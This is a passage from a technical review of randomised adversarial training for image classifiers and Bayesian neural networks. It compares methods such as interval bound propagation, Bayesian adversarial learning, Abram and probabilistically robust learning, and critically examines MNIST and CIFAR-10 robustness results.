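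In the main experiments on MNIST, $r$ is 0 with probability 0.25 and 0.1 with probability 0.75. The average has only two terms, so the program computes it exactly instead of sampling. The result is the exact likelihood of a mixed batch with a clean share of 0.25, except that the worst-case attack replaces the random one. As in the previous section, the loss is bounded on an image that the network fits perfectly without an attack, and here it is at most $-\log 0.25 \approx 1.39$.

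The formula of Wicker and colleagues does not add up to one over the labels, although they describe it as a well-defined probability, because each label has its own worst perturbation. If attacks can move the probability of the first of two labels between 0.6 and 0.9, the minima are 0.6 for the first label and 0.1 for the second, which add up to 0.7. The resulting posterior is therefore closer to the Gibbs posterior of the previous section than to the posterior of an ordinary model of the labels.

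Finding the exact minimum is an NP-complete problem, so Wicker and colleagues use a bound. Interval bound propagation tracks a range for every neuron. It starts with a box in which each pixel can vary by $r$ in either direction. If the inputs to a layer have centres $m$ and half-widths $h$, and the layer has weights $W$ and biases $b$, its outputs have

$$\text{centres } Wm + b, \qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\,h,$$

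where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on both ends of each range. At the output, the program takes the lowest possible score for the true label and the highest possible score for every other label. The softmax of these scores gives a probability that no attack of size $r$ can push any lower.

For the logistic classifier with weights $(1.2, 1.6)$ and a margin of 3, a size of 0.1 gives a half-width of 0.28, so the margin stays at or above 2.72. This bound is exact, but later layers make the ranges too wide. For example, if two neurons copy the same pixel and the output is their difference, the output is always zero, but its computed range is $-2r$ to $2r$. The method can therefore fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

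The bound is differentiable, so Wicker and colleagues could train with it under five inference methods, including HMC and Bayes by Backprop. Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which no attack within the budget can succeed. The best networks had a certified accuracy of 75% on MNIST and 73% on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1, and 50% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255. Networks trained on PGD attacks instead had about 80% accuracy under PGD on MNIST, but a certified accuracy of zero. The guarantee covers a fixed set of weight samples. If the BNN draws new weights for each prediction, it holds only with a certain statistical confidence.

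For Bayes by Backprop, certified accuracy on MNIST rose by about 50 percentage points when the clean share fell from 0.75 to 0.25. This may be partly because, at a clean share of 0.75, a successful attack can raise the loss by at most 0.29.

In a supplementary experiment, Wicker and colleagues drew the attack size from a continuous distribution, taking 10 samples per batch. They tried an exponential distribution with mean 0.1 and a Rayleigh distribution, whose density rises from zero at size zero to a peak at 0.1. With PGD as the attack, accuracy under PGD rose by about 5 points with the exponential distribution and 4 with the Rayleigh. But with interval bounds, both distributions did worse than the two fixed sizes. Both produce a size above 0.2 in about 14% of draws, and Wicker and colleagues found separately that training sizes far above the test budget can harm learning.

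The small gains under PGD are unreliable because this code contains the attack errors that Feng and colleagues found. Those errors don't affect the certified accuracies, which come from training on two fixed sizes.

### Drawing weights and perturbed data in turn

Ye and Zhu (2018) had already made the whole perturbation random in Bayesian Adversarial Learning, which trains a BNN by alternating between two draws. Given a perturbed dataset $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$, the learner draws weights from

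$$p(\theta \mid \tilde{\mathcal{D}}) \propto e^{-\ell_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})}\, p(\theta),$$

where $\ell_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})$ is the total loss on the perturbed data. Given those weights, the adversary draws a new perturbed dataset from

$$p(\tilde{\mathcal{D}} \mid \theta, \mathcal{D}) \propto e^{+\ell_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}) - \kappa\, c(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{D})}.$$

Here $c$ measures how far the perturbed data lie from the original data, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. The penalty replaces a strict budget and makes large perturbations improbable.

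Gibbs sampling draws each of the two unknowns in turn, given the latest value of the other. If both formulas are conditional distributions of one joint distribution over weights and perturbed data, the draws eventually follow that joint distribution. Arce and colleagues prove by contradiction that no such joint distribution exists.

Suppose there is one. To agree with the learner's formula, it must have the form

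$$p(\theta, \tilde{\mathcal{D}} \mid \mathcal{D}) = e^{-\ell_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})}\, p(\theta)\, g(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{D}),$$

where $g$ can be any function that does not involve the weights. Now hold the weights fixed. The same joint distribution says that the adversary draws perturbed data in proportion to $e^{-\ell_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})}\, g(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{D})$. For this to match the adversary's formula, $g$ must satisfy

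$$g(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{D}) \propto e^{2\ell_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}) - \kappa\, c(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{D})}.$$

The right-hand side contains the loss, which depends on the weights, so $g$ depends on them too, contrary to the assumption. The assumption could hold only if the loss split into one part that depends only on the weights and another that depends only on the data. The best weights would then be the same for every dataset, which is not true of any useful network.

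A small example shows the conflict. Suppose there are two weight settings, A and B, and two perturbed datasets, 1 and 2, with equal prior probabilities and equal costs. Setting A has a loss of 0 on dataset 1 and 1 on dataset 2, and setting B has the reverse. The learner picks the setting with the lower loss on the current dataset with probability $e/(1+e) = 0.73$. The adversary picks the dataset with the higher loss for the current weights with the same probability. The chance that the current pair has a loss of 0 is therefore 0.73 after the learner's draw and 0.27 after the adversary's, whereas under a joint distribution it would be the same after both.

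Arce and colleagues stress that their criticism is formal and does not concern the method's practical usefulness. The alternation could still produce robust networks, but one cannot interpret the spread of its weight samples as a posterior.

The conflict arises because a consistent sampler has to take the labels into account. Conditioning on the labels makes perturbations that the network classifies correctly more probable, whereas an adversary wants perturbations that it misclassifies. Arce and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying the attack distribution first and letting the label depend on the attacked input, which defines a joint distribution from the start. Wicker and colleagues object to Bayesian Adversarial Learning for a different reason. They argue that a distribution over perturbations does not protect against the worst one.

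### An adversary with a temperature

Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, kept a similar random adversary but trained a point estimate. Their adversary starts from a uniform prior over all perturbations within the budget and reweights them by the loss:

$$\pi_\gamma(\delta \mid \theta) \propto e^{\gamma\, \ell_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)}, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

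The trainer then minimises the average loss over this distribution. The parameter $\gamma$ is an inverse temperature, so a large $\gamma$ corresponds to a cold, concentrated distribution. If one perturbation causes a loss of 2.3 and another causes 0.3, they are equally likely at $\gamma = 0$. At $\gamma = 1$ the first is 7.4 times as likely, and at $\gamma = 5$ it is about 22,000 times as likely. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, only the worst perturbations remain, which gives the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training. (One sentence of the paper assigns that problem to $\gamma = 0$, which contradicts the limit it has just stated.)

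In high dimensions, $\gamma$ has to be very large before the distribution resembles an attack. For example, if an image has 784 pixels, the loss is linear and the worst perturbation within an $L_2$ budget raises the loss by 1, then the average perturbation at $\gamma = 1$ raises it by only 0.0013, because nearly all directions barely affect the loss. An average increase of 0.9 requires a $\gamma$ of about 3,700.

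Changing the weights also changes the attack distribution, and the training gradient has to include this effect. Ding and colleagues show that the gradient of the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \pi_\gamma}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta\big] + \gamma\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\delta \sim \pi_\gamma}\big(\ell_\theta,\, \nabla_\theta \ell_\theta\big).$$

The covariance gives more weight to attacks with an above-average loss. In effect, each sampled attack gets the weight $1 + \gamma(\ell - \bar\ell)$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss of the samples. With $\gamma = 1$ and three attacks whose losses are 0.5, 1 and 3, the weights are 0, 0.5 and 2.5.

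Ding and colleagues developed Abram, short for Adversarial Bayesian Particle Sampler, to sample the attacks. Each particle is one candidate perturbation and starts at a random point within the budget. It moves by Langevin dynamics, which combines a step up the gradient of the loss with Gaussian noise. If a step leaves the budget, a projection returns the particle to it. After 10 such steps, the program updates the weights using the average over the particles, and the particles continue from where they stopped.

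The basic version uses 128 particles for a single training image. The minibatch version uses one particle for each of 128 images, then applies the same particles to new images in the next batch. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the minibatch version stays close to the original method only if the attacks on different images are fairly similar.

They prove that Abram approaches a limiting random process as the number of particles grows, and that under certain assumptions this process converges to the best weights exponentially fast. They say the guarantee covers only certain simple problems, so the case for using Abram on neural networks depends on experiments.

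They compared Abram with one-step FGSM training from a random start. On MNIST they trained with a budget of 0.2 and tested with 0.1. On CIFAR-10 they trained with 16/255 and tested with 8/255. The Wasserstein attack in the table limits how far brightness can move across the image, and the Bayesian attack draws a sample from the adversary's own distribution. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Attack | MNIST: Abram | MNIST: minibatch Abram | MNIST: FGSM training | CIFAR-10: minibatch Abram | CIFAR-10: FGSM training |
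|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 65.4 | 55.6 |
| PGD | 78.2 | 95.9 | 98.9 | 11.2 | 43.7 |
| Wasserstein | 86.3 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 58.0 | 55.3 |
| Bayesian sample | 92.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 62.5 | 55.8 |

FGSM training did much better than Abram under PGD, especially on CIFAR-10. Abram did better on CIFAR-10 under the Wasserstein and Bayesian attacks, but only because it started from a higher clean accuracy. The Wasserstein attack lowered Abram's accuracy by 7 points and the FGSM-trained network's by less than one. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack lowered the accuracy of minibatch Abram to 5.1% and that of FGSM training to 62.6%. Ding and colleagues conclude that Abram is weaker overall than the conventional method.

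The settings probably explain much of this. Abram trained with $\gamma = 1$, and on MNIST the noise in each step of the basic version had a standard deviation of 0.63 per pixel, three times the training budget. In the minibatch version it was 2, ten times the budget. After projection, the perturbation must have been mostly random noise unless the gradient was unusually large. The Bayesian attack at test time used $\gamma = 1000$ on MNIST, which added very little noise, but it did not lower any network's accuracy on that dataset. Unlike PGD, it does not rescale the gradient, so it may hardly change a confidently classified image. These results are evidence against Abram as Ding and colleagues ran it, but they don't show how well a less noisy adversary with properly scaled steps would train a network.

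### Langevin attacks with random settings

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues randomise attacks in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020; a version appeared in *Statistical Science* in 2024) because an attacker rarely knows the defender's exact model and the defender rarely knows the attacker's method. Their first defence works at prediction time, by inferring which original inputs could have led to the one received. On malware data with 76 yes-or-no features, it raised accuracy under attack from 52% to 66%. This inference takes too much computation for images, so they move the work into training, which only requires simulating attacks on known inputs. Gallego adds in a 2021 thesis, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, that this also makes predictions faster.

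The simulated attack repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell_\theta(x^t, y)\big) + \xi^t, \qquad \xi^t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 2\alpha I).$$

If this attack used the plain gradient instead of its sign, it would be Langevin dynamics targeting a density proportional to $e^{\ell}$, which is the distribution of Ding and colleagues with $\gamma = 1$ and the budget removed. Gallego and colleagues use the sign in their explanation and the plain gradient in their algorithm.

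The settings of the attack are also random. The step size $\alpha$ comes from a gamma or rescaled beta distribution, and the number of steps from a Poisson distribution, so some examples get a short, mild attack and others a long one. Training can also choose randomly between different attacks, although the experiment does not do this. The attack can target randomly drawn weights, or even a different kind of classifier, to represent the attacker's uncertainty about the model.

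As written, the noise again outweighs the gradient. With $\alpha = 0.01$, each step moves a pixel by 0.01 along the sign of the gradient and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. Gradient steps in a constant direction add up faster than independent noise, but they take 200 steps to match it. Gallego and colleagues do not report the step sizes or step counts of their experiment, so it is unknown whether the noise outweighed the gradient there.

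For each clean image $x$ and attacked copy $x'$, training maximises

$$\log p(y \mid x, \theta) + \log p(y \mid x', \theta) - |f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(x')| - |\log p(x \mid \theta) - \log p(x' \mid \theta)|,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the vector of scores before the softmax. The first two terms give the clean and attacked versions equal weight. The third encourages similar scores for both. The fourth treats the network as a model of the images themselves, with an unnormalised probability that it computes from the scores, and asks it to find the two versions equally plausible. The unknown normalising constant cancels in the difference.

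Their algorithm trains a BNN with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to ordinary training steps so that the successive weights become approximate samples from the posterior. It trains several copies of the weights in parallel, each with its own attacks. The objective counts both versions of every image in full, so it counts each label twice. As explained in the previous section, this makes the posterior too narrow.

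Gallego and colleagues tested a small network with 50 hidden neurons on MNIST. They report that their method was substantially more robust to FGSM and PGD than either no defence or standard adversarial training, but they show the accuracies only as curves. They also measured the gap between how plausible the network rates clean images and how plausible it rates PGD-attacked ones. The gap was 2.20 without a defence, 1.76 with adversarial training and 0.07 with their method. The fourth term penalises this gap directly, so the small value mainly shows that the penalty worked.

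The experiment can't isolate the effect of random attacks, because the method also adds the two penalties on differences between the clean and attacked versions. It is also unclear whether the tested network was a BNN. The algorithm samples weights, but the experiment's description mentions ordinary stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which normally gives a point estimate.

### Learning the attack distribution

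Instead of sampling from a fixed formula, a developer can train the attack distribution together with the network. Dong and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, with a point estimate as the defender. In the notation used here, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{p_i} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_i}\big[\ell_\theta(x_i + \delta,\, y_i)\big] + \tau\, H(p_i) \Big\},$$

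where $p_i$ is a distribution over allowed perturbations of example $i$, $H$ is its entropy, a measure of spread, and $\tau$ sets the value of that spread.

Without the entropy term, the adversary would do best to put all the probability on the single worst perturbation, since an average can never exceed the maximum, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. The entropy term prevents this collapse because, for a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s_j$ at pixel $j$, it contains $\log s_j$, which falls without limit as $s_j$ approaches zero. The same logarithm keeps the weight distribution of a BNN from collapsing in variational inference.

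If $p_i$ can be any distribution, the best choice is proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, which is the Bayesian adversary with $\gamma = 1/\tau$. Ding and colleagues sample from this distribution with particles, while adversarial distributional training approximates it with a learned distribution. A learned distribution can adapt to the current network and produce many attacks with little computation, but it misses any pattern of attacks that its chosen form cannot represent.

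A different group, J. Dong, Qu and colleagues (2024), proposed an uncertainty-aware version of distributional adversarial training in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Uncertainty-Aware Distributional Adversarial Training*. Arce and colleagues describe this kind of training as heuristic and contrast it with their own method, which they derive from a joint probability model.

Arce and colleagues also trained BNNs against a learned attack distribution. For MNIST, a small convolutional network takes an image and its label and outputs a mean change and a standard deviation for every pixel. The attack is drawn from the resulting Gaussian. On each minibatch, the program first updates this generator to raise the BNN's loss, then updates the BNN on newly generated attacks. This resembles the training of generative adversarial networks, in which two networks are also trained against each other.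 The model called NN was trained only on generated attacks, and NN50 was trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

Arce and colleagues don't mention an entropy term or a limit on the mean change, so nothing in their stated objective stops the generator from shrinking its standard deviations until its attack is deterministic. They also don't report how much randomness was left after training.

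### A mixture of attack objectives

The remaining model of Arce and colleagues, MIX, randomises what the attack tries to achieve. It is a BNN too. Their main text describes a broad mixture that includes PGD and PGD+, but the formula in the supplement contains only noisy one-step attacks with a step length of 1. In a minibatch of 100 images, 40 receive no attack beyond possible Gaussian noise. The other 60 split equally between three objectives:

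- The cross-entropy attack raises the usual loss, $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$.
- The Carlini and Wagner attack raises the score of the strongest wrong label relative to that of the true one.
- The entropy attack makes the prediction more uncertain.

With only two labels, all three steps point in the same direction when the network classifies the image correctly. When it misclassifies the image, the entropy step points the opposite way, because moving back towards the decision boundary increases the uncertainty. With ten labels the directions can differ more, since the cross-entropy gradient weights the wrong labels by their probabilities, while the Carlini and Wagner objective uses only the most probable wrong label.

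The table gives MNIST accuracies at an $L_2$ budget of 2, under the same tests as for OS50, the half-clean model with the noisy one-step attack.

| Model | Clean | One step | 50-step PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIX | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| NN | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| NN50 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

MIX did better than OS50 in every column, by 1 to 5 points, and Arce and colleagues take this as evidence that diverse attacks help. But under PGD the gap was 3 points and OS50's standard deviation was 6. MIX also had fewer clean images per batch. It trained on the same cross-entropy and entropy objectives that the test attacks use, so the comparison doesn't show that variety helps against unfamiliar attacks.

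NN50 is a better test of robustness to unfamiliar attacks because it never trained on gradient attacks like those used in the tests. It was within a point of OS50 under three of the four attacks, but under PGD it was 7 points worse than OS50 and 10 points worse than MIX. It still learned considerable robustness without the developer having to choose an attack method.

NN's clean accuracy may be low because the generator changed the images so much that the BNN never learned what ordinary digits look like. Another possible explanation is that the generator receives the label and its perturbations reveal that label to the BNN, as in the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found. A BNN that relied on these clues would fail on clean digits, which don't contain them. Accuracy on the generated attacks could help distinguish the two explanations, but Arce and colleagues do not report it.

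## Do randomised attacks protect better than deterministic adversarial training?

In the closest comparison, a BNN trained on noisy one-step attacks kept 67% accuracy under PGD, while one trained on the same kind of attack without noise kept 14%. Arce and colleagues take this as evidence that randomness makes adversarial training more effective. But the network trained without noise was hardly more robust than an undefended one, so the gap may mostly reflect a weak baseline. There is no theoretical reason to expect random attacks to beat deterministic adversarial training that works properly, although they may help where it fails.

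### The average and the worst case

For any distribution $p$ over perturbations within the budget, the average loss cannot exceed the largest:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\big[\ell_\theta(x + \delta, y)\big] \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell_\theta(x + \delta, y).$$

If three equally likely perturbations cause losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the average is 0.9 and the maximum is 2.0. Deterministic adversarial training is designed to minimise the maximum. If it found the exact minimum, no other method could give the same kind of network a lower worst-case loss on the training examples.

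In practice, training never succeeds exactly, so random attacks could still protect better by making the optimisation easier. In N-FGSM, for example, noise keeps one-step training from collapsing. Random attacks could also produce a network that generalises better to new inputs. Finally, they could protect better by exceeding the budget, but then the two methods would have trained their networks against attacks of different strength.

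Arce and colleagues prove that deterministic adversarial training is a special case of their own method, in which the attack distribution puts all its probability on the worst perturbation, the weights have a flat prior, and only the peak of the posterior is kept. Keeping the whole posterior while still using the worst perturbation gives a defence that Sabanayagam and colleagues proposed in 2025. The best version of Arce and colleagues' method must be at least as good as deterministic training, but a particular version, such as the noisy one-step attack, need not be.

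Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, study how far the averaged risk can fall below the worst-case risk. Their classifiers are weighted votes among many models, much as a BNN averages over weight settings. The averaged risk is the probability that a single random perturbation fools the vote. A stricter version draws $n$ perturbations and counts an error if at least one succeeds. They prove that this stricter risk never falls as $n$ grows and never exceeds the worst-case risk. Suppose that 1% of the possible perturbations of an image fool the classifier. One random draw then succeeds 1% of the time and at least one of 100 draws succeeds 63% of the time, while a worst-case attacker always succeeds.

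They also prove that the gap between the averaged and worst-case risks is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of randomly attacked and worst-case examples. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The bound is useless for Gaussian noise and a finite test set, because a continuous distribution almost never hits the exact worst-case point, so the distance is 1.

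An advantage of the averaged risk is that it can be bounded on new data. Viallard and colleagues use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a weighted vote on unseen examples by its training error plus a term that grows with the KL divergence between the learned weighting and a prior one. Their bound on the averaged risk depends on the number of training examples, but not on the number of perturbations drawn for each. In one experiment, a weighted vote of decision trees classified MNIST digits as 1 or 7 under PGD attacks with an $L_2$ budget of 1 and a little added noise. The bound on the averaged error was 6.5% with 95% confidence, and the measured error was 2.1%. Arce and colleagues list such bounds as future work for their own method.

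### Random perturbations without a gradient step

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue that worst-case training is too conservative because a few rare perturbations determine the result. They aim instead for a network that classifies most perturbations of each input correctly, for example 99% of them.

Their training method draws many random perturbations of each input and minimises the average loss of the worst ones. If $\beta$ is the share of perturbations that count as the worst, this average equals

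$$\min_{a}\Big\{ a + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\max(\ell_\theta(x+\delta, y) - a,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best value of $a$ is the threshold that only a share $\beta$ of the losses exceeds. With 20 draws and $\beta = 0.1$, the program would train on the average of the two highest losses. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk. At $\beta = 1$ it is the average over all the draws, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

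In theory, robustness to most perturbations adds little error when inputs have many coordinates. For two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions, Robey and colleagues compare the best linear classifier that is robust to most perturbations with the best possible classifier for clean inputs. The extra error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. If the classifier must be robust to every perturbation, the extra error does not shrink as $d$ grows. They also construct learning problems in which robustness to most perturbations requires far fewer training examples than robustness to all of them, which would give averaged training an advantage in generalisation.

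But this gives little protection against gradient attacks. Random perturbations are almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a network can tolerate nearly all of them and still fail against an attacker who follows the gradient. Even the most harmful of 100 random perturbations of an MNIST image does only about as much damage as a step along the gradient 9% as long.

The experiments confirm this. The next table gives the accuracy of conventional networks in per cent. The $L_\infty$ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. "99% robust" is the share of test images for which the network classified at least 99% of random perturbations correctly.

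| Training perturbation | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: 99% robust | CIFAR-10: PGD | MNIST: clean | MNIST: 99% robust | MNIST: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 | 99.4 | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| Random | 94.2 | 79.2 | 1.1 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 5.2 |
| Worst share of random draws | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 26.0 |
| FGSM | 85.0 | 82.9 | 43.5 | 98.9 | 97.3 | 19.3 |
| PGD | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 94.5 |

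Robey and colleagues' method performed best on the goal it was designed for and kept nearly all the clean accuracy. It gave no protection against PGD on CIFAR-10 and only a little on MNIST.

Viallard and colleagues found a similar difference in their task with 1s and 7s. The error under PGD was 24.5% without a defence, 15.1% after training on random noise within the budget and 2.8% after training on PGD attacks with noise added. That noise was at most 0.01 per pixel and made the perturbation only about 1% longer. The gradient steps must therefore have provided most of the protection. The noisy attack of Arce and colleagues also contains a gradient step, so the large benefit of adding noise to that step needs explaining.

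### Random strategies in a game

Game theory offers one possible answer. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the defender can use classifier A or B, and the attacker can use perturbation 1, which fools only A, or perturbation 2, which fools only B. If the defender always uses A, the attacker chooses perturbation 1 and always wins. If the defender instead picks a classifier by coin toss after the attacker has committed to a perturbation, the attacker wins half the time. The attacker also needs to randomise, because a defender who expects perturbation 1 will always use B.

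When both players toss a fair coin, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium, the subject of *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021). The game-theoretic paper of 2022 approximates such an equilibrium by limiting the players to a finite set of known attacks and defences. Linear programming can then solve the game efficiently from a table of outcomes.

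In adversarial training, however, the attacker moves after the defender, unlike in this game, because the program computes a fresh attack on the current network at every step. An attacker who moves second gains nothing by randomising, since the best single perturbation is at least as harmful as any mixture. Random attacks can help only when the deterministic attack is weaker than the best one. One-step attacks often are, and the network can then learn to resist that attack's pattern without becoming robust in general, as happens in label leaking and catastrophic overfitting.

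A BNN also does not automatically get the benefit of a random defender. If it averages over many weight samples, it gives nearly the same prediction every time, and the attacker can target that average. In the example, this is like combining the outputs of A and B instead of tossing a coin to choose one.

### Noisy against noiseless attacks on MNIST

The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of the noise compares OS50, trained on noisy one-step attacks, with a deterministic baseline trained on one-step attacks. Both networks trained on batches that were half clean and half attacked. Arce and colleagues also trained a second baseline against multi-step PGD to check whether a stronger training attack would change their conclusion. The table gives accuracies on MNIST at an $L_2$ budget of 2.

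| Training | Clean | One step | 50-step PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Deterministic, one step | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Deterministic, multi-step | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| OS50 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

OS50 did better than both baselines in every column. Its higher clean accuracy does not explain this. Of the digits that each network got right without an attack, OS50 still got about 70% right under PGD, while the deterministic networks got only 16% right.

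Chance is also an unlikely explanation, although the reported standard deviations may not reflect variation between training runs. If OS50 varied as much as MIX did in one supplementary experiment, the gap of 53 points would be only about two standard deviations. Better evidence against chance is that all five networks trained on random attacks scored between 0.47 and 0.70 under PGD, while the two deterministic ones scored 0.14 and 0.15.

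So the gap is probably real for these networks. It is less clear whether random attacks are better than deterministic adversarial training in general, because the deterministic networks did so badly. Adversarial training normally makes a large difference on MNIST. In the experiments of Robey and colleagues, PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 94%. They used an $L_\infty$ budget, so we can't use that figure to predict accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 2. But the deterministic networks here gained only 8 or 9 points over networks with no defence, which suggests that something limited their training.

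### Were the baselines trained for a smaller attack?

Arce and colleagues give accuracies for the multi-step baseline at a range of test budgets, and these suggest what the limit was:

| Test budget | 0.51 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 50-step PGD | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Up to a budget of about 1, the network is fairly robust, and a 50-step attack does no more damage than a one-step attack, so the loss must be close to linear over that distance. Beyond 1, accuracy falls quickly and the multi-step attack becomes much stronger than the one-step attack, as one would expect from a network trained at a budget of about 1 and tested at 2. Arce and colleagues don't state the training budget of the MNIST baselines, but they used a step length of 1 in MIX and in all their CIFAR-10 training.

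If OS50 also used a step of length 1, it had the same mismatch between training and testing, but its noise made the training attack larger. The total length of the perturbation overstates this effect because most of the noise is perpendicular to the gradient. A better measure is how far the decision boundary must be from the clean image for the network to withstand the noisy attack.

Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance $D$. The gradient step moves the image towards it by $\varepsilon$, and the noise then carries the image across if its component in that direction exceeds $D - \varepsilon$. This component is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. To classify 99% of the noisy attacks correctly, the network needs

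$$D \ge \varepsilon + 2.33\,\sigma.$$

A noiseless attack only requires $D > \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ raises the required distance to 1.23, which is still too small to protect the image at a test budget of 2. Raising it to 2 would take $\sigma = 0.43$, and the typical perturbation would then be 12 long.

The explanation for the gap therefore depends on the missing value of $\sigma$. If it was around 0.4, OS50 trained against a substantially stronger attack than the baseline, and a deterministic attack with a longer step might have done as well. If it was 0.1 or less, then at least in this simple picture, the larger attack cannot explain the gap, and the noise must have helped in some other way, such as by smoothing the loss or keeping the network from fitting the exact pattern of the one-step attack.

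### Catastrophic overfitting and hidden gradients

The one-step baseline's accuracy falls from 0.44 under a single-step attack to 0.14 under PGD, which resembles catastrophic overfitting. If the baseline did overfit this way, the noise might have helped OS50 by preventing it, as it does in N-FGSM.

But this is unlikely, because catastrophic overfitting is a failure of one-step training, and two networks trained without it also drop. The undefended network falls from 0.32 to 0.06 and the multi-step baseline from 0.41 to 0.15. In a typical collapse, accuracy under the one-step attack also stays close to clean accuracy or exceeds it, whereas here it is only half as high. The collapse is also rare under $L_2$ attacks at the usual budgets. More likely, a budget of 2 takes all three networks beyond the range where a single gradient is reliable.

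Testing the baseline at its own training budget would show more clearly whether it had collapsed. If it had, PGD would succeed at that budget while the one-step attack failed. The published figures use twice that budget, where even the one-step attack may behave differently, so they can't completely exclude a collapse.

Part of OS50's advantage could also come from how it was tested. All four attacks that Arce and colleagues report rely on gradients. Training on one-step attacks can hide a network's gradients, as Schwinn and colleagues warned, and attacks that average poorly over random weights had already made Adv-BNN look stronger than it was. PGD did more damage to OS50 than a single-step attack did, which is some evidence that its gradients are not hidden, but a gradient-free attack would still be a useful check.

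The remaining doubts come from missing controls. A fair comparison would train deterministic networks at several budgets, including 2 and above, and use the best one. It would also include a BNN trained on the noise alone, to test whether the noise protects these BNNs by itself or only when combined with a gradient step.

### The CIFAR-10 results

On CIFAR-10 the advantage of random attacks was much smaller. Arce and colleagues trained convolutional networks with a step of length 1 and tested them at an $L_2$ budget of 2, averaging the results over two independent runs. The accuracies were:

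| Model | Clean | One step | PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Deterministic | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| MIX | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

MIX leads by 6 points under PGD, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. The deterministic baseline is strong this time, gaining 29 points over the undefended network. But besides the noise, MIX has three attack objectives instead of one, and it samples its weights, while the baseline may have had fixed ones. Either difference could account for the 6-point lead.

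The accuracy of the undefended network raises a larger problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.74.$$

Every perturbation within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 is therefore also within an $L_2$ budget of 2, so an attacker with the $L_2$ budget should do at least as much damage. Yet the undefended network of Robey and colleagues scored 1.3% under the $L_\infty$ budget, while this one scored 44% under the $L_2$ budget.

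The defended networks' scores are just as surprising. If their accuracy really is 79% at an $L_2$ budget of 2, it must be at least 79% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The best one-step method in Pan's comparison reached about 50% at that $L_\infty$ budget, under a stronger test.

A different input scale could explain part of this. Many programs standardise images by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about a quarter of the brightness range. If the experiment used such images, a budget of 2 would correspond to about 0.5 on the original scale, and the comparison with 8/255 would no longer hold. Arce and colleagues do not give the input scale in their account of the experiment.

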